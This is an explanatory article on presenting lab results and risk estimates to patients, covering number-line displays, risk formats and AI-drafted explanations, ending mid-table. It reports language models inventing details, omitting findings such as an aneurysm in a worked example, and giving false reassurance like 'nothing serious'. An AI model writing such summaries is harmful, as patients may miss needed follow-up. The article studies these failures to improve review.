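The researchers randomly assigned people to see one of four horizontal number lines. The simple line marked only the standard range. Another was divided into colored blocks with labels such as "borderline high", and another used a color gradient to show how far the value was from the standard range. The harm-anchor line added a mark to the simple line, labeled "Many doctors are not concerned until here", at 100 for platelets, 160 for ALT and 3.0 for creatinine. People rated how alarming and how urgent each result felt from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

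| Result | Harm anchor | Simple line | Colored blocks | Color gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets 135 × 10⁹/L | 3.66 | 3.72 | 3.94 | 3.73 |
| ALT 80 U/L | 3.08 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| Creatinine 2.2 mg/dL | 3.52 | 4.09 | 3.99 | 3.91 |
| Platelets 25 × 10⁹/L | 5.09 | 5.26 | 5.20 | 5.30 |
| ALT 360 U/L | 5.32 | 5.44 | 5.35 | 5.39 |
| Creatinine 3.4 mg/dL | 4.71 | 4.81 | 4.58 | 4.74 |

Compared with the simple line, the anchor lowered the perceived urgency of an ALT of 80 by 0.92 points and of a creatinine of 2.2 by 0.57. It did not change the perceived urgency of any extreme result by a statistically significant amount, so there was no sign that it made people complacent about dangerous values. It also helped people tell the two ALT results apart, widening the gap in perceived urgency between 80 and 360 from 1.44 points to 2.24.

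The anchor also made people less likely to say they would seek urgent care. Among people shown an ALT of 80, 55.8% of those who saw the simple line said they would contact a doctor urgently or go to a hospital, compared with 34.7% of those who saw the anchor. For a creatinine of 2.2, the figures were 56.7% and 35.2%. These are large drops, but more than a third of people who saw the anchor still wanted urgent attention for a result well below it.

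The anchor had almost no effect for the platelet count. The researchers suggest that it works best when the standard range is narrow and the possible values vary widely, as with ALT. A platelet count 50 to 100 below the range already means a real change in risk, so a slightly low value is close to the anchor.

People rated all four displays as about equally helpful and trustworthy, so a hospital that chose its display by asking patients which one they liked would have missed the effect.

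The results were hypothetical, and making patients feel less urgency is an improvement only when a result isn't urgent. That makes the creatinine example a little worrying. A steady 2.2 may be nothing new for someone with known kidney disease. But if a patient's last reading was 0.9, a 2.2 suggests that her kidneys have lost more than half their filtering capacity, and most doctors would want to hear from her that day. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the right mark depends on the patient and that clinicians may reasonably disagree about where to put it.

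Later designers have not always kept the cautious wording. The prototype portal in *User-Centered System Design for Communicating Clinical Laboratory Test Results* omits "many" from its label, "Doctors are not concerned until here", which implies that no doctor would worry about a result short of that point.

### Number lines, colored blocks and goal ranges

The systematic review *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* (van der Mee, Schaper and colleagues, 2024) covered 18 studies and recommended horizontal number lines that show either the standard range or a personal goal range. People were generally most satisfied with lines divided into colored blocks. The choice of display mattered most for normal and slightly abnormal results, since people recognized extreme ones in any format.

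The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sixteen of the 18 studies used only made-up results, and the one study that recorded what patients did after seeing their results tested only one format. Number lines do well on what people understand, prefer and say they would do, but there is little evidence on how they affect what patients actually do.

Goal ranges help people with a long-term condition, who may be unable to reach a "normal" result. In an experiment with 6,766 American adults, which both reviews include, replacing the standard range for hemoglobin A1c with a goal range made out-of-range results less discouraging and helped people judge their urgency more accurately. Showing both ranges worked less well than showing the goal alone. Colored blocks, which people tend to like, were more discouraging than simpler lines or tables. This matters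 for a patient whose result may stay in a red block for years even though her treatment is going to plan.

Lustria and colleagues reviewed 39 studies published up to April 2026 and were more cautious. They agreed that visual displays usually stop people from overreacting to slightly abnormal results, but found several failures.

- For *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals*, 20 kidney transplant patients used three displays, including one with horizontal bars that gave each value some context. Eye tracking showed that patients looked at the bars for longer, but no display significantly improved their reading of the risk. They struggled most with medium-risk results and often chose the wrong follow-up. With 20 people, the study could have detected only a large improvement.
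- Among 144 older adults, a graphical display made low-risk cholesterol and diabetes results seem more serious than a plain, verbal or video version did.
- Of 24 people who looked at a graph of potassium results over time, 18 found at least one feature confusing. Only two said they would seek urgent follow-up for an out-of-range value, though a potassium level far from normal can disturb the heart's rhythm.

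In design workshops, many people assumed that high HDL cholesterol was bad because they expected high numbers to be bad. In fact, higher HDL usually goes with a lower risk of heart disease. A number line should therefore mark which end is good.

The closest thing to a real-world test took place at one American medical center, where adding patient-friendly educational material to results made no meaningful difference to how often patients messaged the clinic. In 2024, 17.4% of the results that patients viewed led to a message within a day. The hospital didn't test harm anchors, and some of those messages were surely sensible, but the finding is a reason to expect smaller effects in a clinic than in an online experiment.

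### An ALT of 80 shown three ways

Suppose Elena, 58, started taking a statin two months ago, and a routine test shows an ALT of 80 U/L. Her laboratory's standard range is 10 to 40.

| What Elena sees | What she may make of it |
|---|---|
| **Table row:** "ALT 80 U/L, standard range 10–40, HIGH" | Her result is twice the upper limit, and nothing tells her whether that is serious. People tend to find slightly abnormal results most urgent in this format |
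| **Colored blocks:** 80 falls in an orange block labeled "moderately high" | She is some way from the red block, but orange still looks like a warning. In the experiment, 58% of people who saw blocks would have sought urgent care |
| **Harm anchor:** 80 falls between the standard range and a mark at 120 labeled "Many doctors are not concerned until here" | Her result is high but short of the mark. In the experiment, where the mark was at 160, 35% would have sought urgent care |

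Elena's clinic puts the mark at 120 because doctors commonly reconsider a statin when ALT stays above three times the upper limit. Since 80 is closer to 120 than to 160, the mark may reassure her less than it reassured people in the experiment. It should still be at 120, because it is meant to show her accurately when her doctor would act.

The mark also needs a few words beneath it: "Small rises can happen after starting a statin. We'll repeat the test in six weeks. Call us today if your skin or eyes look yellow." The message includes these symptoms because they can make even a modest result urgent. If no clinician has chosen a mark that suits a patient, the portal should show the line without one.

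### Absolute and relative risk

A risk estimate has no units and no normal range, so its wording has even more influence. An absolute risk is the share of a group of people who will develop a condition over some period. A relative risk compares the risks of two groups, as in "twice the risk" or "a 50% reduction". Nobody can work out an absolute risk from a relative one without knowing the absolute risk in the comparison group.

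Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, studied what people assume when they aren't told the starting risk. They worked with BBC News on a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. One version stated that eating more than two portions a week lowered the risk by 50%. The other gave the risk as 9 in 100 for people who ate the most mushrooms and 19 in 100 for those who ate the fewest. The website randomly assigned readers a version where their browser settings allowed it, and 1,093 of them completed a survey.

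Readers who saw only "50%" gave median guesses of 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true figures, but half of them were wrong by at least 11 points on the higher risk. Readers who had seen the absolute figures had a median error of zero. The comparison favored them because they only had to remember the figures, but a patient would have the same advantage if her portal showed them to her. Readers rated the absolute version no harder to understand and no less interesting. Four-fifths of the readers had a degree, so less educated readers might find either version harder.

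Relative risks are also more persuasive than absolute ones. Farmer and colleagues cite an older study in which 57% of patients would have chosen a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% when they read the same benefit in absolute terms. In another study, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective after reading the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% after reading the absolute reduction.

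Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 101 studies of how people compare probabilities and found strong evidence that presenting relative risks makes people more willing to act. This happened in 14 of the 17 findings on relative risk and intentions. Stories about other patients and information about what other people chose had a similar effect. Some clinicians may welcome this when the treatment is good, but a hospital that picks the persuasive format makes part of the decision for the patient without telling her.

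Even with absolute figures, the wording can affect how much people worry. People worried less about a side effect when researchers described it as 3 more people in 100 on top of a baseline of 10 than when they read "13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100". Charts can also distort risks. An icon array is a grid of small figures, with those who get the disease colored in. Leaving out the uncolored figures makes the difference between two risks look larger, so a fair chart shows everyone. People tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays, but a bar chart can mislead if its axis stops just above the tallest bar.

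### Counts, time frames and the average person

Patients can misread a risk when they don't know which group it describes or over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids, recommends wording such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". The shorter "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leaves out the group and the period.

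Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* that counts out of 100 or 1,000 are easier to calculate with than "1 in X". With "1 in X", the larger number stands for the smaller risk, so 1 in 71 can look worse than 1 in 36. Ancker, Benda and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that the format also changes how large a risk feels. A portal should use the same denominator for every risk on the page. A denominator of 1,000 suits small risks because it gives whole numbers of people, such as 28 in 1,000 instead of 2.8 in 100.

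The same risk can look large or small depending on the period it covers. A five-year risk of 28 in 1,000 is about 6 in 1,000 each year if the risk is steady. Benda and colleagues found too little research on time frames to recommend one. The sensible choice is the period that matters for the decision, used for every figure the patient has to compare.

It is also unclear whether to show the average person's risk. In one study, people thought a drug's benefit mattered more when they believed their risk was above average, even though the researchers had told everyone the same risk. In another, adding the average to a chart made no difference to how people judged the benefits of exercise. An average helps patients interpret an unfamiliar number, which is a good reason to include it, but it has to describe people of the same age and sex. A 70-year-old's risk of almost any disease will look alarming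 beside the average adult's. An average may also falsely reassure a patient whose risk of a common, serious disease is below average.

### Showing uncertainty

A risk estimate has two kinds of uncertainty. Even with a perfect estimate of 28 in 1,000, a patient can't know whether she will be one of the 28. The estimate may also be wrong because the model was trained on data from too few people or from people unlike her.

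Designers have tried to convey chance with moving graphics, such as icon arrays in which the colored figures jump around at random. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found that moving graphics didn't improve understanding compared with still pictures, and one made it worse.

There is less evidence on how to show patients the uncertainty in an estimate. None of the 101 studies of comparisons that Benda and colleagues reviewed tested a way of doing this. A cautious approach is to give a range in the same units as the risk, say where the range comes from, and ask a few patients to explain it back before the display is released. Technical measures such as positive predictive value belong in a lower layer, with an explanation. If the range includes the average, the portal shouldn't tell the patient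 that her risk is above average.

### Letting patients change the inputs

Software can recalculate a risk instantly, so designers often add sliders that let patients see how losing weight or stopping smoking would change their risk. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, tested an interface of this kind for type 2 diabetes. It showed the predicted risk beside the population average, along with the spread of risks in the population, the factors that drove the prediction and the model's limitations. Users could change age, weight and smoking status.

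Fifteen people, 28 years old on average and mostly with a science or technology background, explored the screen while pretending that a sample patient's data were their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored their actual understanding from interviews. Of the nine people with complete scores, six understood the screen better than they thought, and eight understood the adjustable inputs better than they thought. One person greatly overestimated their understanding of both.

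The study had only nine participants, all young and technically trained, which is too few for a test of statistical significance. The researchers who built the screen also scored the answers, so the encouraging results are weak evidence. The interviews are more useful. One participant didn't know what "T2D" meant, and another couldn't tell whether the risk covered the next ten years or a lifetime. The technical performance figures meant little to someone who wasn't sure what the model was predicting.

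The sliders caused a more serious problem. One participant lowered the weight and saw the predicted risk rise, and another found that smoking had no effect on it. This happened partly because the software changed weight while keeping cholesterol and everything else fixed, which can produce a combination that was rare or absent in the model's training data. Sliders also make it easy to mistake predictors for causes, so a patient might conclude that losing weight is dangerous.

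The screen did little to motivate people to change their habits either. One participant said he had learned that he should look into diabetes more, but had no "solid takeaway" for changing his life tomorrow. Several wanted specific advice on diet. The study had no comparison group or follow-up, so it can't show whether interaction changes behavior.

Among 181 studies on showing health probabilities, Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher found 24 on animated or interactive graphics, and no strong evidence that these work better than still ones. In two of the studies, people used calculators with adjustable risk factors, for bowel cancer and diabetes, and judged their own risk no more accurately than people who read similar information. A still chart can also be printed, which helps patients without good internet access. A hospital that wants a slider for adjusting risk factors should first test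 it against a printed page, and leave out any input whose effect the model can't estimate.

### "Double the risk" or 14 more people in 1,000

Owen is 61, and his hospital's software estimates his chance of a stroke in the next five years at 28 in 1,000. The average for men his age is 14 in 1,000.

The portal could tell him, "You have double the average risk of stroke." That is accurate, but it would also be accurate if his risk were 2 in 1,000 and the average 1, or 280 in 1,000 and the average 140. A risk of 280 in 1,000 would justify much more worry. The portal could also write, "Your risk is higher by 14 people in 1,000." This is accurate too and sounds much milder, but it omits the average risk.

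Neither sentence is good enough alone, and giving both risks takes little more space:

"Out of 1,000 men your age with health records like yours, about 28 will have a stroke in the next five years and 972 won't. Among 1,000 average men your age, about 14 will. Software made this estimate, and the true figure for men like you is probably between 22 and 36."

The range comes from the hospital's own check. Among 2,000 past patients with estimates close to Owen's, 56 had a stroke within five years, or 28 in 1,000, give or take about 7. If the hospital had only 200 such patients and six of them had a stroke, the range would be about 14 to 64 in 1,000. In that case the range would reach down to the average, and the portal should show Owen a note that his risk may be no higher than other men's.

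Owen's doctor suggests a blood pressure drug. Suppose it cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter, from 28 to 21 in 1,000 over five years, and causes fainting in 5 more people in 1,000. A leaflet with the phrases "25% fewer strokes" and "only 5 in 1,000" for fainting makes the benefit look far larger than the harm. Per 1,000 people, the drug prevents 7 strokes and makes 5 more people faint. A stroke is usually much worse than a faint, but Owen works on roofs, so he asks his doctor how soon after starting the drug people tend to faint.

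## Using AI to write the explanation

A hospital can write Owen's paragraph once and reuse it for thousands of men by changing the numbers. That doesn't work for a scan report, which each radiologist words differently, or for a dozen blood results that only make sense together. Few doctors have time to write a plain version of every report, so hospitals, software companies and patients use language models instead. How far patients can rely on these summaries depends a good deal on who checks them before the patients read them.

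### Who controls the text

Stanford Health Care's records system includes an AI tool that drafts comments on laboratory, imaging and pathology results, which a clinician must approve before the patient sees them. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with primary care clinicians from January to March 2025, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Physicians can edit each draft before sending it through the portal, according to Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* (2025). The report itself does not wait for approval, so under immediate release the patient may have read it hours before receiving the explanation.

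Stanford has used AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) drew on 146,681 messages from a three-month period, each with an AI draft and the reply the clinician sent.

Other software explains results inside the portal while the patient waits, so no clinician can approve each answer. Oracle, which sells hospital record systems, announced such a portal in September 2025 and planned to release it in 2026. Epic, a larger rival whose software Stanford uses, announced a patient assistant called Emmie in August 2025. The vendor writes the model's instructions and the hospital decides whether to turn the feature on, so what a patient gets in late 2026 depends on where she is treated.

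Patients who use a consumer chatbot choose which records to paste in or connect, and the chatbot's maker decides how it answers. The hospital controls neither. A patient who pastes in half of a report gets an explanation of that half. The same question can also produce different answers, as happened to the columnist whose heart grades changed.

*More than Decision Support* (2026) draws on diaries that patients kept about using chatbots while they sought care. One woman with gum disease used a chatbot's suggestions to prepare three questions for her appointment, about crown materials, chewing after surgery and discoloration. Another, who had an ovarian cyst, wrote down a chatbot's rule that normal changes last a day or two, while worrying ones last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. The first use is safer, because a dentist hears the questions and can correct any misunderstanding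 behind them. The second patient had to apply her rule alone, and it didn't cover severe pain on the first day.

### Patients mostly prefer the AI's version

Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, surveyed patients attending for breast imaging at two hospitals in Milan. They chose ten real reports, five from mammograms and five from ultrasound scans, ranging from normal to highly suspicious for cancer, and asked ChatGPT-4 to simplify each one in 50 words. Patients read the radiologist's report and the AI version side by side, in random order and without knowing which was which. The 314 patients made 2,965 comparisons and chose the AI version in 63.3% of them. They gave it one of the top two scores for comprehensibility 68.1% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the radiologist's report. They chose the AI version about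 as often for the most suspicious reports (62.4%) as for normal ones (64.8%).

Twenty physicians had judged the same pairs beforehand, knowing which text came from AI. They personally preferred the radiologist's report in 74.0% of evaluations, but thought the AI version better for patients in 81.0%. These preferences are consistent, since physicians need the measurements and exact terms. Because the radiologists had written their reports for other doctors, the study shows that patients prefer a short plain text to a technical one, but not whether they would prefer the AI's plain text to one written by a radiologist.

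Anand, Ghersin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, studied MRI reports on fistulas, abnormal tunnels between the bowel and the skin near the anus. The researchers randomly assigned 61 patients at a London hospital to a simple or a complex case. Each patient read both the original report and a GPT-4o summary, unlabeled and in random order. On a five-point scale, patients rated the summary easier to understand by 1.19 points for the simple case and 1.60 for the complex one. They trusted the two texts about equally and expected to have nearly as many follow-up questions after reading the summary, so summaries may not greatly reduce the number of messages patients send to hospitals.

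Tailoring the text to the reader has had mixed results. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) tested Patiently AI, an app that rewrites a medical note for an adult, a teenager, a child or a carer in a friendly, informative or reassuring tone. Fifty-four adults compared five invented notes with the app's versions, and 70.0% of their responses favored the app. On a scale where 5 meant a strong preference for the AI, the three versions written for adults scored between 4.07 and 4.30, while the teenager's version scored 3.41 and the child's 3.46. No teenagers or children took part, so the lower scores may only mean that adults dislike reading text meant for younger readers.

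*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 38 small studies covering 12,922 simplified reports, found the same preference. On average, lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 and of the AI versions at 4.04. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI's models, most often GPT-4, and newer models probably write at least as well.

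### Liking a text, understanding it and acting on it

These ratings measure how clear a text felt. A patient can find a text clear and still misread it, like the Penn patients who confidently took an uncertain genetic result for a negative one. Magni and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test comprehension, and the fistula study had patients rate their own comprehension.

Lamb tested participants' understanding with 11 factual questions, such as which drug the doctor had added, and they answered 98.1% correctly. They might have scored nearly as well without the app, because they had seen the original note as well as the app's version, and two-thirds of them had been to university. The study had no comparison group that saw only the original note.

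There is even less evidence on what patients do after reading a summary. Shah and colleagues report that one Stanford clinician used the tool less because patients replied to AI-drafted explanations with more questions. Those questions could mean that patients were confused or that they were engaging with their results for the first time. When the American medical center added educational material to its results, it had no meaningful effect on messages, which is a reason not to expect much from clearer text alone. But better explanations could still help, since Magni and colleagues cite research linking poor understanding of mammogram results to missed follow-up.

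A useful trial would randomly assign patients to receive their own report with or without an AI summary. A researcher would phone a week later and ask what the scan found, how certain the finding was, and what should happen next and when. The hospital would count how many patients had the recommended follow-up on time. Only two of the 38 studies Alabed and colleagues reviewed randomly assigned patients to receive one version or the other.

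### What the summaries get wrong

In the fistula study, at least two clinicians checked each of 250 AI summaries against the original report. They judged that 212 (84.8%) reflected the report and that 29 (11.6%) contained invented details, usually a wrong position for the fistula, which doctors describe by the hours on a clock face. The researchers had asked the model for clock positions and for recommendations to the patient, and some of the recommendations also had no basis in the report. Asking a model for details the report may not contain can easily lead it to invent them.

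The clinicians rated six of the 250 summaries as capable of mild harm and none as capable of worse. These ratings were based on the assumption that clinicians would check a summary before making any decision about care, so they apply less well to patients who read a summary alone.

Omissions are often more dangerous than made-up details because nothing on the page looks wrong. Some fistula summaries left out hernias and pelvic lumps that the radiologist had noticed in passing. A model told to summarize a fistula scan could easily treat a lump as a side issue, though the lump may matter more to the patient. Splitting the source into parts may help. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* reports expert ratings of summaries of heart patients' records. Experts agreed that the text was complete in 92% of ratings when the model worked through one segment at a time,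 and in 78% when it received the whole document at once. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the segmented version scored slightly lower for correctness.

**Oversimplification** keeps the finding but loses what makes it important. Lamb asked 15 clinicians, researchers and medical writers to judge ten of the app's explanations. They flagged a possible safety problem in 19 of 150 evaluations, and nine of the ten explanations were flagged at least once. In eight evaluations the explanation played down a serious condition, in six it added general advice that wasn't in the note, and in five a patient might misinterpret it.

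Reading-level targets can make this worse. The usual formulas measure sentence and word length, so deleting a difficult finding improves the score. Models also struggle to reach the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends, according to *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies.

False reassurance can come from tone alone. In Lamb's study, the explanation that the most reviewers flagged (five of 15) told a carer about a patient's falls in the app's "reassuring" tone. The falls came from a drop in blood pressure on standing, and a carer who feels reassured may do less to prevent the next fall. When an app offers reassurance as a setting, the user chooses the tone before the model processes the note. I would remove that option for any note that records a new diagnosis or an unexplained symptom.

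A Spanish evaluation published in *Scientific Reports* found similar faults in smaller models. Researchers at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid had experts in accessible writing produce three plain versions of each of 50 medical reports, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026). They used these texts to train and test six models from four families. All four families produced oversimplified text, invented or altered details, and incoherent passages with broken sentences or sudden jumps. The models had between one and seven billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the best-known chatbots, so their error rates are weak evidence about ChatGPT's. The results still matter because a hospital can run a model of that size on its own computers without sending records to an outside company. Spanish hospitals may soon have more reason to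 try this, since a decree that takes effect in January 2027 sets requirements for understandable documents in health care and other public services.

In their meta-analysis, Alabed and colleagues estimated an overall error rate of 7.2% from 13 studies and a clinically significant error rate of 0.9% from only two. Today's models probably make fewer mistakes than those studied. Even so, at a rate of 0.9%, a hospital that released 100,000 summaries a year would send out about 900 with a clinically significant error.

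### A hurried clinician misses mistakes

Clinician approval should catch these errors, but the best test of whether it does had discouraging results. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The researchers made sure four drafts contained errors, then looked at what the physicians sent.

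According to Epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patients were at risk, but they also didn't face the time pressure of a full waiting room.

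Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a finding that human editing cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors tend to be visibly wrong words, whereas a language model's mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of its text. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

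Careful review takes time, and saving time is the main reason hospitals want drafts. Of the 244 clinicians who tried Stanford's tool, 93 answered a survey, and their median estimate of the time saved was 1.1 minutes per result. They were mostly positive, but they made 13 negative comments about accuracy and only 2 positive ones. One wrote that some laboratory results were "not addressed or incorrectly addressed." NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per ordinary message, though the mental effort of reviewing them may cancel out the saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent.

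AI drafts that explain a result seem to be the hardest to fix. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which physicians spent the most time per message editing clinical interpretations. Scheduling edits took more time in total, but only because there were so many of them.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages and estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete. It didn't measure time, and Dartmouth's hospital network hadn't allowed the models to draft replies to live messages. The study therefore doesn't quite support the claim in Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, that physicians may spend longer editing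 AI drafts than they would spend writing.

Their main score combines two shares: how much of the draft the clinician could keep (precision) and how much of her own reply the draft already contained (recall). Suppose a doctor would have written four sentences and the AI drafts eight, two of which match hers. Precision is 2 in 8 and recall is 2 in 4. The score is their harmonic mean:

2 × 0.25 × 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33

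The researchers interpret this as a 33% reduction in editing. That is true compared with a useless draft, which would require the doctor to delete eight sentences and write four. Compared with starting from a blank page, she writes two sentences instead of four, but she must also read eight and delete six. Whether that saves her time depends on how fast she reads and how much she trusts the draft.

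The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another, scored 0.24, so the models' drafts were about as close to a doctor's own reply as a colleague's reply was. Much of the editing therefore reflects doctors' differing judgment and style, and no general model can remove that part.

More worryingly, 36% of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from three small models without special training. The models' drafts included a medical assessment, such as an explanation of a test result, 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant. A summary that explains a result without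 any questions to the patient has the same weakness, because it can miss a fact that would change what the result means.

### Labeling the text

Patients seem to like AI's writing, but less so when they are told that AI wrote it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each participant read replies to imaginary messages about a prescription refill, a drug side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. The researchers randomly varied whether a physician or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. Separately, they varied whether a label named a human author, an AI author or no author, so some labels were deliberately false.

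| | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply | 85.0% |
| A physician wrote the reply | 75.6% |
| Label named a human author | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |
| Label named an AI author | 78.0% |

On a five-point scale, AI authorship raised satisfaction by 0.30 points, and an AI label lowered it by 0.13 compared with a human label. There was no sign that one effect depended on the other, so an AI reply labeled as AI would still have scored about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply labeled as human. The label's effect did not clearly vary with the seriousness of the topic. Most participants whose education was on record had a college degree, and all had volunteered to advise the hospital, so other patients may react more strongly.

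Cavalier and colleagues conclude that a small loss of satisfaction doesn't justify hiding the use of AI, because the source of medical information matters to patients. That seems right even where no law requires disclosure. A hospital that hides the source to protect its satisfaction scores would also struggle to justify that choice to a patient who found a mistake.

Choosing the wording is harder. When 893 of the participants ranked five labels, a third put first the one saying that Dr. T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools." People probably liked it because it names the doctor as the author and never mentions AI, but it would be false if the doctor sent the draft unread. UC San Diego Health uses a more open label, which tells patients that software generated part of the message automatically and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. That is accurate only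 if the physician did both, and in Biro's simulation many didn't edit at all.

The records system knows whether a clinician opened a draft and changed it, so it can choose the label itself:

- "AI drafted this explanation. Dr. Ortiz read and edited it."
- "AI drafted this explanation. Dr. Ortiz approved it without changes."
- "AI wrote this explanation. No clinician has checked it."

The last label belongs on anything a portal generates while the patient waits. Each label should appear next to a link to the original report and a way to reach the care team. A physician who knows that patients will see the words "without changes" may also read the draft more carefully, though nobody has tested this.

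### How to check one summary

A reviewer who reads the summary first tends to confirm its contents without noticing what was left out, so the review should start with the source.

1. Before opening the summary, list every finding in the report, every statement of doubt, and every recommended action with its date.
2. Look for each item in the summary. Anything missing is an omission, and the reviewer has to decide whether the patient needs it.
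3. Trace every sentence of the summary back to the report. Check numbers, left and right, and the word "no" with particular care. A sentence without a source may still be true, but a clinician has to agree with it before it stays.
4. Read the first sentence and the adjectives again. Ask whether the patient would come away about as concerned as the radiologist thinks she should be.
5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the report to read the summary and say what the scan found and what happens next.

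This takes a few minutes, longer than the 1.1 minutes that Stanford's clinicians thought they saved. A hospital could reserve the whole procedure for reports that contain a new finding or a recommendation, and use steps 2 and 3 for the rest. A patient using a chatbot can do a shorter version by checking that every item under "Impression" or "Conclusion" in her report appears in the chatbot's explanation.

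Suppose Victor, 68, has an ultrasound because his abdomen hurts after meals. The radiologist writes:

> Several gallstones, largest 9 mm. Gallbladder wall not thickened. Liver and right kidney normal. Pancreas partly obscured by bowel gas. Abdominal aorta 3.4 cm. Conclusion: Gallstones without inflammation. Small aortic aneurysm; repeat ultrasound in 12 months.

The hospital's software drafts this for his doctor to approve:

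> Good news! Your scan shows nothing serious. You have a few small gallstones, which are common and may explain your pain after meals. Your gallbladder isn't inflamed, and your liver, pancreas and kidneys look normal. Eating less fat may help.

The draft is friendly, and it answers the question Victor came in with. His doctor makes her list from the report first, then compares.

| Report | Draft | Verdict |
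|---|---|---|
| Gallstones, largest 9 mm | "a few small gallstones" | Fine |
| No inflammation | "isn't inflamed" | Fine |
| Liver and right kidney normal | "liver, pancreas and kidneys look normal" | The report doesn't mention the left kidney |
| Pancreas partly obscured | Pancreas "normal" | Invented |
| Aneurysm, 3.4 cm | Nothing | **Omitted** |
| Repeat ultrasound in 12 months | Nothing | **Omitted** |
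| Nothing | Gallstones "may explain your pain" | The doctor agrees and keeps it |
| Nothing | "Eating less fat may help" | Added advice; the doctor will discuss diet at his next visit |
| Nothing | "nothing serious" | False reassurance |

Victor's aneurysm is a widening of the main artery in his abdomen. At 3.4 cm it is very unlikely to burst soon, but it can grow without symptoms, so the repeat scan matters more to his safety than anything in the draft. If the doctor had only checked the draft's sentences against the report, she would have caught the error about the pancreas but could still have missed that the draft left out the aneurysm. Victor would probably have rated the faulty draft highly because it was short, clear and cheerful.

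She sends this instead:

> You have several gallstones, which may explain your pain after meals. Your gallbladder isn't inflamed. The scan also shows that your aorta, the main artery in your abdomen, is wider than normal. Doctors call this a small aneurysm. It is unlikely to cause trouble at its present size, but it can grow, so you need another ultrasound in 12 months. Gas hid part of your pancreas from the scan.

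Victor can see from the label underneath that AI drafted the message and his doctor edited it. She books the repeat ultrasound before sending the message, in case he never opens it.

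## When the AI and the clinician disagree

Victor's doctor could catch the mistakes in his summary because she had the radiologist's report to check it against. The problem is harder when software reads the scan itself and flags something that the radiologist considers harmless. It may take months to learn which reading was right, and someone has to decide before then whether the patient sees the flag.

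### A 2 mm difference on a lung scan

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) tested how people react to conflicting readings from an AI and a clinician. They asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Each person read the result in an online record and in a transcript of a follow-up conversation.

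The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions, built from two possible readings of the same nodule. In the milder reading, the nodule measured 7 mm and had a 1–2% chance of being cancer, and the advice was to repeat the scan in six months. In the more worrying reading, it measured 9 mm and had a 5–15% chance of being cancer, and the advice was to have an immediate PET-CT, which also shows how active the tissue is.

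| Version | Agreement with the radiologist's advice (1 to 6) | Chose the test the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, 7 mm | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI both 7 mm | 4.55 | 63.3% |
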